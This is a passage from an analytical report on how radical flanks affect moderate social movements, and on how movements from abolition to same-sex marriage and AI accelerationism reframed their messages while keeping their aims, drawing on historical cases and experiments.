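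Large foundations also had their own reasons to prefer moderates. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation gave its largest grants to the National Urban League and the NAACP. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes a preference for established organisations working in education and law, and quotes a Ford programme officer who favoured "rational" action. Fear of more radical groups may have influenced Ford, but a cautious foundation might well have chosen the same grantees in a decade with less unrest. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* dates the Field Foundation's first support for the NAACP to 1953, seven years before the student sit-ins.

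A large grant from donors who fear the radicals doesn't always help a moderate group, because the donors may want a say in what it does. *The Price of Civil Rights* links a substantial change in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the twentieth century to its biggest funder at the time, the American Fund for Public Service.

Haines also counted legislation as a gain. Four federal laws passed in 1964 and 1965, including the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League during a racial crisis. In Morgan's summary, Haines links such laws to actual and threatened violence by groups like the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers. But the Panthers formed in October 1966, after all four laws had passed, and the Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. The crisis that preceded these laws came mainly from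 sit-ins, marches, and violence by white officials and mobs. If radicals helped pass the laws, most of the credit belongs to those who used radical but nonviolent tactics.

### Civil rights: the votes

In a 2020 study, the political scientist Omar Wasow examined the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared the Democratic vote share in counties that had a Black-led protest within 100 miles during the previous two years with the share in similar counties that had none. The Democrats were by then the party of civil rights. To gauge white opinion, he limited the comparison to counties that were at least 90% white.

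Nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, and nearby violent protest lowered it by between 2.2 and 5.4 points, depending on the method. Riots don't happen at random, however, and whatever made a city riot might also have turned its white neighbours against the Democrats. Wasow used rainfall to address this problem. After the assassination of King on 4 April 1968, violence broke out in well over a hundred places, but less where it rained. By comparing counties that were wet and dry in the following week, he estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic share by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rain earlier or later in April, when there was little violence, had no detectable relation to the vote.

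The weather test makes a causal effect much more believable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. Ordinary comparisons of the same April violence found a Democratic loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Nearby counties also tend to get similar rain, so a single week of it provides fewer independent comparisons than there are counties. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming that the violence had reduced the Democratic vote by about two points in the affected counties. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs. A small effect could matter because Nixon's margins were thin in several states.

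Newspaper coverage suggests how protests could change the votes of people many miles away. In a sample of articles about 500 protests, the wording depended more on what the protesters did than on what the police did. Articles described peaceful protests in the language of rights even when police beat the marchers, and violent protests in the language of riots even when police held back. In polls, the share of Americans naming civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, during a wave of nonviolent protest. In August 1967, after a summer of riots, about 41% named crime and disorder.

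Haines and Wasow could both be right. The NAACP could have had its largest budget yet in 1968 while the political coalition it depended on was losing the White House. A group that judged the radicals' effect only by its own finances would have missed the larger political loss.

But violence didn't always move policy in one direction. Researchers have linked the 1960s riots to higher police spending and, in some conditions, to higher welfare spending. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilised some voters and increased support for certain education ballot measures. Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s are a poor guide to today, because racial tension was near its peak and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

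### Environmental campaigns

Radical demands alone can sometimes help moderates. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben and his group 350.org began pressing American universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. The organisational researchers Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman later found that divestment made limited headway in the American climate debate, but that liberal policies that had been on the margins, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. The campaign was legal and peaceful, so opponents had little violence to denounce. It's hard to know how much of the change McKibben caused, since many other people were also trying to revive the climate debate in those years.

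The most visible achievement of disruptive climate groups is drawing attention to their cause. Extinction Rebellion blocked central London for ten days in April 2019. According to YouGov polling cited by Waging Nonviolence, the share of Britons who ranked the environment among the country's top issues rose from roughly 18% to 28% within two weeks. Other events may explain some of that rise, because the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change and Greta Thunberg visited Parliament during the same two weeks.

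Insulate Britain shows that a protest group can draw attention to an issue without securing the policy it wants. In September 2021 its members began sitting down on motorways around London, demanding that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and produce a plan for every home by 2030. The psychologist Colin Davis found that mentions of the word "insulation" in British newspapers roughly doubled, so the coverage wasn't only about traffic. But in February 2022 the group announced that it had failed. The government did set up a £1 billion insulation scheme later that year, but by then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sent gas prices soaring, which gave ministers a much stronger reason to act than the blockades had. It remains unknown whether the blockades helped the older charities that lobby for warmer homes.

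Protest law in Britain tightened over the same period. Nadel writes in *Just Stop Oil may be reviled* that the Conservative government explicitly cited Insulate Britain, Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil to justify its clampdown. Nadel runs Social Change Lab and is broadly sympathetic to disruptive protest, which makes the admission more credible. He also reports that five Just Stop Oil members who joined a video call to plan disruption received sentences of up to five years.

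Insulate Britain's motorway blockades probably helped to extend a clampdown on protest that was already under way. Waging Nonviolence attributes a new policing bill to Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain, but ministers introduced the bill in March 2021, six months before Insulate Britain's first blockade. That November, after two months of blockades, ministers tried to add tougher clauses, including a new offence of locking oneself to people or objects. The House of Lords rejected these, but many of them returned in the Public Order Act of 2023. The original bill also gave police new powers over noisy marches, which affect groups that don't block roads.

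American environmentalists faced a harsher response. The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network with no formal membership, set fire to buildings and vehicles from the late 1990s on. Its 1998 fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, caused about $12 million in damage. Although the group's arsonists killed nobody, by 2005 an FBI official was calling environmental and animal rights extremism the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Federal agents arrested a group of the arsonists that winter, and a judge in Oregon treated several of their crimes as terrorism at sentencing, imposing prison terms of up to 13 years.

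Some of the government's response to the arsons also affected activists who had set no fires. In 2010 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported on FBI investigations of advocacy groups, including Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), in the years after the 2001 terrorist attacks. The report criticised the FBI for classifying some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism, which could put people on a watch list. The arsonists were not solely to blame, because the 2001 attacks had made the authorities quicker to see terrorism in general, but their fires gave the FBI a reason to look at environmentalists in particular.

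### Animal campaigns

The Animal Liberation Front, which began in Britain in 1976, has a similar structure and uses similar tactics. It also provides one of the clearest cases of an illegal act helping a legal group. In 1984 activists broke into a University of Pennsylvania laboratory that studied head injuries in baboons and took the researchers' own videotapes. PETA edited the tapes into a short film, campaigners occupied a government office, and in 1985 the health secretary suspended the laboratory's funding. The break-in helped PETA by giving it evidence, not by making it look moderate in comparison, and that help depended on what the tapes happened to contain.

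Later campaigns led to new laws. In Britain, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty targeted a company that tested products on animals, along with its suppliers, investors and their staff. Waging Nonviolence lists it among the campaigns that led to legislation against protest. In the United States, a jury convicted six of the campaign's activists in March 2006 under a 1992 law. That November, Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which covered threats and property damage aimed at anyone connected with a business that uses animals. Prosecutors had already won convictions under the older law, so the radicals may have done more to make the new one politically easy to pass than to make it necessary.

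The Act explicitly exempts lawful protest and boycotts. Five activists sued over it, saying it had frightened them out of legal campaigning, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2014 because it saw no real threat of prosecution. Their complaint is some evidence of a chilling effect, though people suing to overturn a law have good reason to describe its effects as serious. Court records would not show whether the Act also deterred people who never sued.

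Meanwhile, other groups were negotiating with food companies over the treatment of farm animals, and some of them also run pressure campaigns. The Humane League, for example, typically asks a company in private to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and starts a public campaign if the company refuses. Because the same people run the campaign and the negotiation, they can promise to end the campaign if the company agrees. This solves the problem in the bargaining example, where the radicals carry on regardless.

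Separate groups have found this harder. PETA launched a campaign against McDonald's in 1999 and suspended the protests the next year after the company set new welfare standards for its egg suppliers. McDonald's had already hired the livestock scientist Temple Grandin to help audit its slaughterhouses, so both pressure and cooperation may have contributed. Whole Foods adopted welfare labels with the support of mainstream animal groups, but the grassroots network Direct Action Everywhere then targeted it with protests, calling the labels a fraud. An executive who saw this might reasonably conclude that conceding to moderates won't prevent protests. It is unclear whether this has made any company less willing to sign a welfare pledge.

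### Armed groups beside unarmed campaigns

Single cases can support almost any view of radical flanks, so comparisons across many campaigns are useful. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examines 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. All sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede, so the unarmed groups were moderate only in their tactics. The study checks each campaign for armed groups that either came out of it or fought the same opponent separately, and it counts partial successes as failures.

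| Armed group | Campaigns | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |
| From within the campaign | 29 | 41% |

Neither the difference between 60% and 46% (P = 0.136) nor the larger difference for armed groups from within the campaign (P = 0.094) is statistically significant by the usual standard. A rough 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 33 percentage points worse with an armed group to 4 points better. If the two sets of campaigns were otherwise alike, this range is consistent with substantial harm and makes a large average benefit unlikely.

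Turnout may explain the difference. Campaigns with an armed group nearby had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others, after adjusting for country size. Larger campaigns were more likely to win. When Chenoweth and Schock accounted for turnout, the estimated disadvantage from an armed group shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3, although turnout figures covered only 80 of the campaigns. This is consistent with violence harming campaigns mainly by keeping ordinary people at home.

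The researchers then looked for eight possible mechanisms, four helpful and four harmful, in four campaigns. They chose cases in which the violence either came before the unarmed campaign or began at its height, so that a small campaign could not have caused the violence.

Communist guerrillas in the Philippines took up arms in 1969 and were still fighting when mass protests against Ferdinand Marcos began in 1983. The guerrillas made the peaceful opposition more attractive to the middle class and to the United States, but they also gave Marcos an excuse for repression. Chenoweth and Schock judge that these effects roughly cancelled out. In Burma in 1988, the army also cited long-running rural insurgencies to justify crushing protests in the cities. No important foreign ally was willing to abandon the government, so the protesters didn't benefit from looking moderate by comparison. Some young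 people then left to join the insurgents, which weakened the unarmed movement further.

In South Africa, violence set back civil resistance in the 1950s and 1960s but gave it some help in the 1980s. Riots in 1952 gave the government grounds for new laws against a disciplined civil disobedience campaign, even though its organisers had condemned the riots. The African National Congress (ANC) turned to armed struggle in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the state had destroyed its armed wing and civil resistance had stopped. In the 1980s the ANC's attacks were few, largely symbolic, and aimed at facilities rather than white civilians. The attacks raised morale and helped to spread a culture of resistance, while strikes and boycotts did most of the damage to the regime. Chenoweth and Schock call the net effect weakly positive.

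Repression was the only one of the eight mechanisms present in all four cases. Armed groups did not protect unarmed protesters from the state in any of them, nor did they create the crisis in which the moderates won. Those are two of the most common arguments for having a violent wing, though four cases are too few to refute them. The argument for protection is stronger in the American South, where armed guards such as the Deacons for Defense did shield civil rights workers from attack.

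Other statistical work is less discouraging. Tompkins's findings on progress and repression come from *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015), which used a later version of the same data. The results may differ from Chenoweth and Schock's partly because the studies measure different outcomes, since a campaign can make progress without removing a government. An older study by William Gamson, which Chenoweth and Schock discuss, covered 53 American groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that less militant organisations were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were present.

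### Which came first?

The effect of radicals on moderates is hard to isolate in historical cases, because whatever led radicals to appear may also have affected what happened to the moderates. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who reads about radicals.

The bias can make radicals look either more harmful or more helpful than they are. A small or losing campaign may turn to violence out of desperation, as the ANC did after the government banned it in 1960. The violence would then look harmful even if the campaign was going to fail anyway. Chenoweth and Schock regard this as perhaps the most troubling weakness in their statistics, because it could also explain why campaigns with armed groups are smaller. A fast-growing movement attracts both new radicals and new donors, so radicals can look helpful when they are only another sign of growth. This could also explain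 Haines's funding figures. Gamson concluded that violence by American protest groups was a symptom of success rather than its cause.

Most research on positive flank effects looks at one movement at a time, often a famous American one that won. Researchers rarely study the radical wing of a campaign that collapsed within a year and left no records. Campaigners also select their examples, and those who cite the suffragettes are choosing a cause that almost everyone now supports.

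With weekly records of protest, turnout and arrests for many campaigns, researchers could at least see whether violence came before or after a fall in turnout. Wasow's use of rain goes further, because rain is unrelated to how well a movement is doing, but it works only for events that bad weather can stop.

### When moderates gain and when they lose

Moderates seem to gain most often when outsiders can easily tell them apart from the radicals. The Philippine protesters had no ties to the guerrillas, and the Catholic Church could back them while condemning the communists. In Texas, women's organisations campaigned from the late 1950s to the early 1970s for an equal legal rights amendment to the state constitution. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) finds that conflict within the movement helped. Chenoweth and Schock explain that it let moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals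 and so appeal to political leaders. But separation wasn't enough in Burma, and the ANC did well without it in the 1980s.

The effect on moderates depends heavily on the type of radicalism. The more convincing gains, from the sit-ins to fossil fuel divestment, came from people who broke conventions and sometimes laws but did not attack anyone. Violence against people makes it easy for officials to refuse a movement's demands and for newspapers to write about disorder. Property damage falls between the two, and the arson cases suggest that a government can treat it as terrorism even when nobody is hurt.

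The effect also depends on what the moderates need. A group that relies on grants and private meetings can benefit from a frightening rival even if that rival disgusts the public. A group that needs crowds has more to lose, because the people it hopes to recruit may stay at home. A group that needs votes in a legislature risks a backlash among people who have never heard of it.

Finally, moderates need someone on the other side who can agree to their demands. Regulators with discretion, companies with a brand to protect and foreign governments looking for a better ally have all at times turned to moderates to avoid radicals. A strong government with no reason to compromise is more likely to repress both. Researchers drew these conditions from a few cases whose outcomes they already knew, so the conditions are more useful for spotting danger than for planning a campaign around a radical wing.

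## How have other movements changed their message but kept their aims?

Campaigners who need officials or voters to agree with them often ask for less than they want, or give reasons other than their own. Opponents of slavery and animal farming, and supporters of climate policy and same-sex marriage, all did one or both. The laws they sought, their spending and what they told their supporters help show whether their aims stayed the same.

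### Slavery: the trade first

On 22 May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London against the slave trade. Within weeks they had to decide whether to attack slavery as well. Granville Sharp wanted to, but the other members refused, according to Harmer's chronology of the campaign.

The committee's members expected that ending either the slave trade or slavery would end the other. They thought that planters who could no longer buy people from Africa would have to keep the people they already held alive and healthy, and would in time allow them some rights. The trade was also the easier target. Parliament clearly had power over commerce and could enforce a ban with warships, but nobody was sure it could control what happened on a plantation. Attacking only the trade left the planters' property alone, so the committee could deny that it meant to free anyone.

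The laws the committee sought and the money it spent concerned only the slave trade. It began with £136 in subscriptions, printed 2,000 copies of a pamphlet arguing that the trade killed British sailors and enriched only a few people, and sent Thomas Clarkson to the slave ports to gather evidence. An outsider who checked the committee's proposed laws and spending would have concluded that it had no plans to end slavery itself, because only the members' discussions among themselves suggested that it did.

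Opponents of the British abolitionists suspected that they wanted to end slavery itself, not only the slave trade. On 17 March 1807, the day after the House of Commons passed the ban on the trade, Earl Percy proposed freeing all children born to slaves after some future date. Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, lists the debate as *HC Deb 17 March 1809 vol 9 cc142-6*, misdating it by two years. Sir Charles Pole was delighted because the motion showed the "cloven foot" that the abolitionists had tried to hide. William Wilberforce, their leader in Parliament, replied that the trade had always been their "sole point" and that they were ready to reject emancipation when others proposed it. The playwright and MP Richard Sheridan said it was dishonourable for anyone to want to go further and keep it secret. Wilberforce then explained that he had never disavowed the wish for eventual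 freedom. The House adjourned because only 35 members were present, too few to continue.

Wilberforce's two statements are barely compatible, and the first put him on record against the larger aim. The committee's prediction was also wrong. In most of the sugar colonies, deaths continued to outnumber births after 1807, and the planters made no move towards freeing the people they enslaved. Campaigners didn't found a national society against slavery itself until 1823, and even then its title referred to "gradual" abolition.

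A year later Elizabeth Heyrick, in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, attacked the leaders of her own side. She called gradualism "the very master-piece of Satanic policy" and thought slaveholders must have invented it. Her best argument was that strong feeling doesn't last, so a movement that agrees to wait loses the anger it needs to win. People who tolerate a wrong for one year, she argued, will learn to tolerate it indefinitely. She pointed out that many families had given up West Indian sugar in the 1790s but returned to it after the slave trade ban, believing slavery would now end by itself. She gave no evidence for her claim that slavery would collapse if a tenth of the country stopped buying the sugar.

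Wilberforce and other gradualists tried to suppress the pamphlet, according to the Women's Print History Project. More than 70 women's anti-slavery societies formed after it appeared, and Quakers in the World's *Elizabeth Heyrick* reports that Wilberforce told the movement's leaders not to speak at their meetings. Heyrick, treasurer of the Birmingham women's society, threatened to cut off the women's money. In 1830 the national society dropped "gradual" from its title.

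Parliament passed emancipation in 1833, paid the owners £20 million, and made most of the freed people keep working as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The preface to an American reprint of Heyrick's pamphlet credits her with changing the leaders' minds. She probably helped, but a large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and the reform of Parliament in 1832, through which the planters lost many of their seats, may have mattered more. It is also unclear whether the narrow demand of 1787 was a mistake, because a committee that had demanded emancipation as well might have waited just as long for it and failed to win the trade ban.

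### Animals: does a bigger cage help?

For thirty years, animal advocates have debated the question Heyrick raised. In the 1970s and 1980s the philosophers Peter Singer and Tom Regan gave the movement a radical message, that humans had no right to treat animals as they did. By the 2010s its largest campaigns asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and many groups had replaced the word "vegan" with "plant-based".

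The legal scholar Gary Francione objected early, in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996). He called such advocates "new welfarists" because they want to end animal use but pursue better treatment as a means to it. He argues that this means defeats the end. Producers accept mainly the reforms that suit them economically, and welfare laws leave animals as property, so the owner's interests prevail whenever the two conflict. Shoppers who feel better about eggs may buy more of them, and negotiating over cages takes time away from persuading people to stop eating animals. In 2005 Singer and more than a dozen animal groups signed a letter welcoming Whole Foods' new welfare standards. Abolitionists like Francione saw in this as clear a betrayal as Heyrick had seen in Wilberforce's gradualism.

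Reformers answer that hens are suffering now and that the campaigns work. The share of American laying hens kept outside cages rose from well under 10% around 2010 to roughly 40% in 2024. Producers don't always profit, either. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that by mid-2016 California's housing rules had left the state with about 35% fewer hens than it would otherwise have had, though farms elsewhere could make up some of the difference. There is also some evidence against Francione's claim about complacency. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found that news coverage of animal welfare slightly lowered American demand for pork and poultry. But coverage of cruelty may put people off meat while a "cage-free" label reassures them.

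Francione can reply that Americans ate more eggs per person in 2019 than in 2010. Neither side knows how many eggs Americans would have eaten without the reforms. There is good evidence that the campaigns changed how hens live, but only poor evidence on whether they brought the end of animal farming closer or pushed it further away.

Animal welfare reformers seem to have mostly kept their aims. The laws are modest, but the reformers' demands have grown from ending cages for hens to changing how chickens raised for meat are bred and slaughtered. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of cage-free campaigns, has also funded work on replacing meat. PETA still tells its supporters that animals are not ours to eat, even though it once gave an award to Temple Grandin, who designs slaughterhouses.

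A more practical reason to change the vocabulary is that it can affect what people choose. Patrycja Sleboda and colleagues offered 7,341 Americans a choice between a food basket with meat and dairy and one without. When the second basket was labelled "vegan", 20% chose it, compared with 27% when the same basket was labelled "plant-based" and 42% when it was labelled "healthy". A campaigner who only wants people to eat the food therefore has little reason to mention veganism, but one who also wants them to think differently about animals loses a chance to make that case by leaving it out.

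### Climate: reasons that lead elsewhere

Environmentalists in the 1970s said that resources were finite and that people consumed too much and needed to use less. American climate campaigners later shifted towards talking about benefits, such as green jobs in the 2000s, less childhood asthma when the Obama administration regulated power plants, and, more recently, cheap electricity.

The climate movement's change of message shows in the names of laws. The American Clean Energy and Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate, was named for energy and security. Its central provision was a declining cap on most of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, which climate campaigners had wanted all along. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a less clear example. It was the largest American climate law so far, but it had no cap. It subsidised clean energy,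 and it also tied new leases for offshore wind to new leases for oil and gas. Its supporters still cared about emissions, but they accepted what 50 Democratic senators would vote for.

Clean energy subsidies were expected to win Republican support because much of the investment went to Republican districts. The jobs did lead 18 House Republicans to ask their leaders in August 2024 not to repeal all of the tax credits. But the next year, most of those still in the House sided with their party and voted for a law that ended many of the credits early.

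Public opinion had split along party lines long before. In Gallup's 1998 survey, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about 42% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said so. New frames didn't stop this split, probably because people on each side took their cues from politicians and media they trusted, and fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks had spent years giving Republicans reasons to doubt. Opponents can also counter a frame with an opposing one, such as answering "jobs" with "energy bills". Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested newer justifications for climate policy, including green jobs and health, on Americans in 2016 and found that they raised support no more than the older justification of reducing climate risk.

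Another weakness of benefit frames is that they can lead the audience to support a different policy. Someone who wants energy security may conclude that the country should drill for more oil. Someone who wants cheap power will favour gas wherever it costs less than solar. These frames work for climate campaigners only as long as prices and supply favour their policies.

### Marriage: from rights to commitment

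After California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008, its supporters had lost all 30 state ballots on the question, according to Third Way's *Marriage for Gay Couples* (2014). Third Way, a centrist think tank that worked on the campaign for same-sex marriage, polled voters who were undecided or favoured only civil unions. *Talking to the Middle*, its guide for supporters, reports that 58% of these voters said couples like themselves married to declare their love and commitment publicly, while 22% said they married for rights and benefits. When asked why gay couples wanted to marry, these voters were 20 points less likely to say commitment, and just as many said rights.

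Campaigners had encouraged that answer by constantly talking about the 1,138 federal rights that came with marriage. Six in ten people who thought gay couples wanted commitment supported letting them marry, while six in ten of those who thought they wanted rights opposed it. Third Way concluded that campaigners should talk about commitment. The poll can't establish that this would change anyone's mind, because people who already disliked the idea of gay marriage may have been more likely to assume that couples were motivated by material gain.

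Freedom to Marry launched a $10 million advertising campaign after analysing 85 sets of data covering six years of research, according to the gay news site Towleroad (2011). In November 2012 campaigners in four states used the commitment message and won all four votes.

The campaign's legal goals, spending and internal language all indicate that its aim stayed the same. It sought legal marriage before and after it changed its message, and spent its money on winning it. *Talking to the Middle* says openly that the movement's base cares about the 1,138 rights and that the middle doesn't, and Freedom to Marry published similar advice with the Movement Advancement Project. In court, lawyers kept arguing for constitutional rights and won on those grounds in 2015, after which Freedom to Marry closed down.

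Both messages about same-sex marriage, love and legal protections, were also true, so opponents had no deception to expose. When the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked same-sex couples why they had married, 93% said love and 75% said legal protections. Some activists on the left objected, but mostly to the goal itself. In 2006 a group of them called for legal recognition of many kinds of household instead of a campaign for one traditional institution.

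The new message's contribution is less certain than Third Way suggests. In Gallup's polls, national support for same-sex marriage had already risen from 27% in 1996 to 53% in 2011, as more people came to know someone gay and younger voters replaced older ones. Medical Xpress (2010) describes an experiment in which more than 1,400 Americans answered one of six versions of a question on same-sex marriage, and the wording made no difference. However, changing a phrase in a survey is a much weaker test of messaging than years of advertising. The Stanford Social Innovation Review credits the message research with transforming the movement, but also warns against attributing the victory to messaging alone.

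The legal scholar Hunter (2019) leaves open whether the marriage campaign's approach can work in conflicts over redistributing wealth or opening up government, which that campaign never faced. Letting gay couples marry took nothing from anyone else, but strict limits on AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, so a fight over them looks more like the conflicts Hunter leaves open.

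### Experiments on moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the values of people who oppose it. The argument is still about right and wrong, unlike one that promotes a popular side benefit. *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) builds on research suggesting that American liberals care most about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The study found that environmental videos and newspaper columns relied mainly on arguments about harm.

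They then gave 308 people one of three texts. The first described the harm people do to nature. The second described how filthy and contaminated the environment had become, with pictures such as one of a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read about harm, and 0.39 higher than those who read about neckties. They were also more likely to believe in global warming. Liberals scored about the same whichever text they read, and among people who read about contamination, liberals and conservatives had almost the same environmental attitudes.

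Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) extended the idea to other issues. Ninety-three liberals wrote arguments to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a $50 prize draw for those who succeeded. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, and 34% contradicted them. Conservatives writing for liberals did little better. The researchers then wrote the arguments themselves and measured support on five-point scales.

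| Position | Reframed argument | Compared with | Audience | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's health care law | Uninsured people spread disease (purity) | Fairness argument | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| High military spending | The army helps poor people rise (fairness) | Loyalty and authority argument | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples are proud, patriotic Americans (loyalty) | Fairness argument | Conservatives | 0.58 |
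| English as official language | Immigrants who learn it face less discrimination (fairness) | Unrelated text | Liberals | 0.42 |

These are large effects for a page of text, but there are reasons for caution. The samples were small, between 258 and 306 people, and the "conservatives" were often not very conservative. In the marriage experiment, the estimate for conservatives describes someone at about 4.9 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. Liberals in that experiment were 0.44 points less supportive after reading the loyalty text than after the fairness text. Neither group differed clearly from liberals who read about skiing, but the gap is a hint that a message aimed at opponents can do less for a movement's own base.

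Later tests were less encouraging. Kim, Hammond and Milfont's preregistered study, *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023), gave 705 Americans either a plain environmental message or one that stressed loyalty, authority or purity. None of the three moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. With the plain message, intentions to do things like recycling fell by 0.15 points, on a seven-point scale, for each step to the political right. The purity message changed that slope by an estimated −0.03 points per step (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.08). Erasing the gap would have required a change of +0.15, so the data are consistent with the message closing about half the gap at most. However, the messages were short, and the plain one also mentioned protecting "the places we live in", which may have sounded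 a little like an appeal to loyalty. Kim and colleagues also cite an unpublished failure to replicate a different reframing study.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. It compared the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The purity message, which describes pollution as filth, was among the more successful, according to a summary by ScienceUpFirst. But persuasiveness varied little between the parties. The purity message therefore seems to work slightly on everyone, whereas the theory holds that it works on conservatives because it matches their values.

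Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, offer a possible explanation. In three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives ranked care and compassion as their top value. Messages matched to a person's top value helped modestly, but mismatched messages backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaigner who assumes that conservatives want to hear about purity or patriotism may therefore lose some of them.

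A few percentage points can still decide a close vote. In 2012, same-sex marriage campaigners won their four states with 51% to 54% of the vote. A gain of a few points would hardly be noticeable in a partisan gap of more than 30 points, like the one over global warming.

### When the aim follows the message

Goal drift happens when a group gradually replaces its original aim with the one its public message describes. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. People join because of the message, donors fund the work it describes, and leaders make public promises that they later find hard to take back. After ten years, the members who remember the original aim may be a minority.

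The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, came close to this between 2007 and 2010, when it accepted more than $25 million from the natural gas industry for its campaign against coal. Most of the money came from the head of one drilling company. Gas burns more cleanly than coal, so the money suited a message about clean air and lower emissions. But gas is also a fossil fuel, and some of the club's members were fighting drilling near their homes. A new director turned down further donations, and members learned about the earlier ones from the press in 2012. The spending check would have revealed the problem years earlier if outsiders could have seen the accounts.

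What a movement does after a victory can also show whether its aims have changed. The marriage campaigners got what they wanted and closed their organisation. Animal groups that won cage-free pledges asked for more. After Britain banned the slave trade, abolitionists took 16 years to found a national society against slavery itself. In the meantime, they worked on enforcing the ban and getting other countries to adopt it. That looks more like delay than a change of aim, though people on the plantations remained enslaved throughout.

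Opponents look for gaps between a group's message and its aims, and they can allege one even where none exists. HumaneWatch, a project of a lobbying group with food industry money, tells donors and farmers that the Humane Society of the United States secretly wants to end meat. In 2019 the chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the congresswoman behind the Green New Deal, told Governor Jay Inslee's climate director that the plan had begun as a way to change the whole economy, not as a climate measure. A reporter was present, and conservatives, who had been making the same claim for months, quoted the remark for years. Aims that a group has already stated openly are harder to use against it. Pole's accusation in 1807 that Wilberforce was hiding his hope for eventual freedom would have been easier to answer if Wilberforce had already mentioned that hope.

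## How have advocates of faster AI changed their message?

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) were much more open than Wilberforce, and began with the aim that was hardest to win support for. The pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that several people replied by asking what e/acc was. On 1 June, according to Know Your Meme, Jezos told AI's would-be gatekeepers to help "unleash the beast, or get out of the way". Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

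Over the next four years, advocates of faster AI shifted their public arguments from physics to economic growth, and then to China, jobs, small firms and the difficulty of following a different AI law in every state.

### From physics to growth

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning. They started from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy, which life does well and intelligent life does better. They considered markets a form of intelligence too, because markets direct resources to the companies that use them best. Regulators, they argued, can't steer such a chaotic system because their models of it are too simple, and their rules reduce the variety that lets it adapt. They concluded that governments should leave the market to find uses for AI.

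Jezos and bayeslord called this following the "will of the universe". They also wrote that e/acc had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they valued intelligence whether or not it was human. Some supporters, including Jezos, thought intelligence would have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

Even if the physics is right, no one can infer from it what people should do. A commenter under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Voters and legislators could also learn little from the argument about what faster AI would do for them.

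Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave more ordinary reasons. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that prosperity comes from technology, that markets direct it better than planners do, and that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He called deaths caused by slowing AI down "a form of murder". He also said that a "demoralization campaign" against technology had run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

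Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is angrier than the e/acc notes but milder about the future of humans. It lists Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints" and repeats their case for markets. But Andreessen leaves out their indifference to whether intelligent life stays biological. He hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more and insists that people will always be the masters of technology.

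The investor Garry Tan softened the message of effective accelerationism (e/acc), describing it as "nonpartisan" and devoted to human abundance, and himself as a moderate Democrat. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic, a blogger from an older accelerationist circle, was amused to see Tan admit that e/acc was a centrist version of accelerationism.

### China, small firms and jobs

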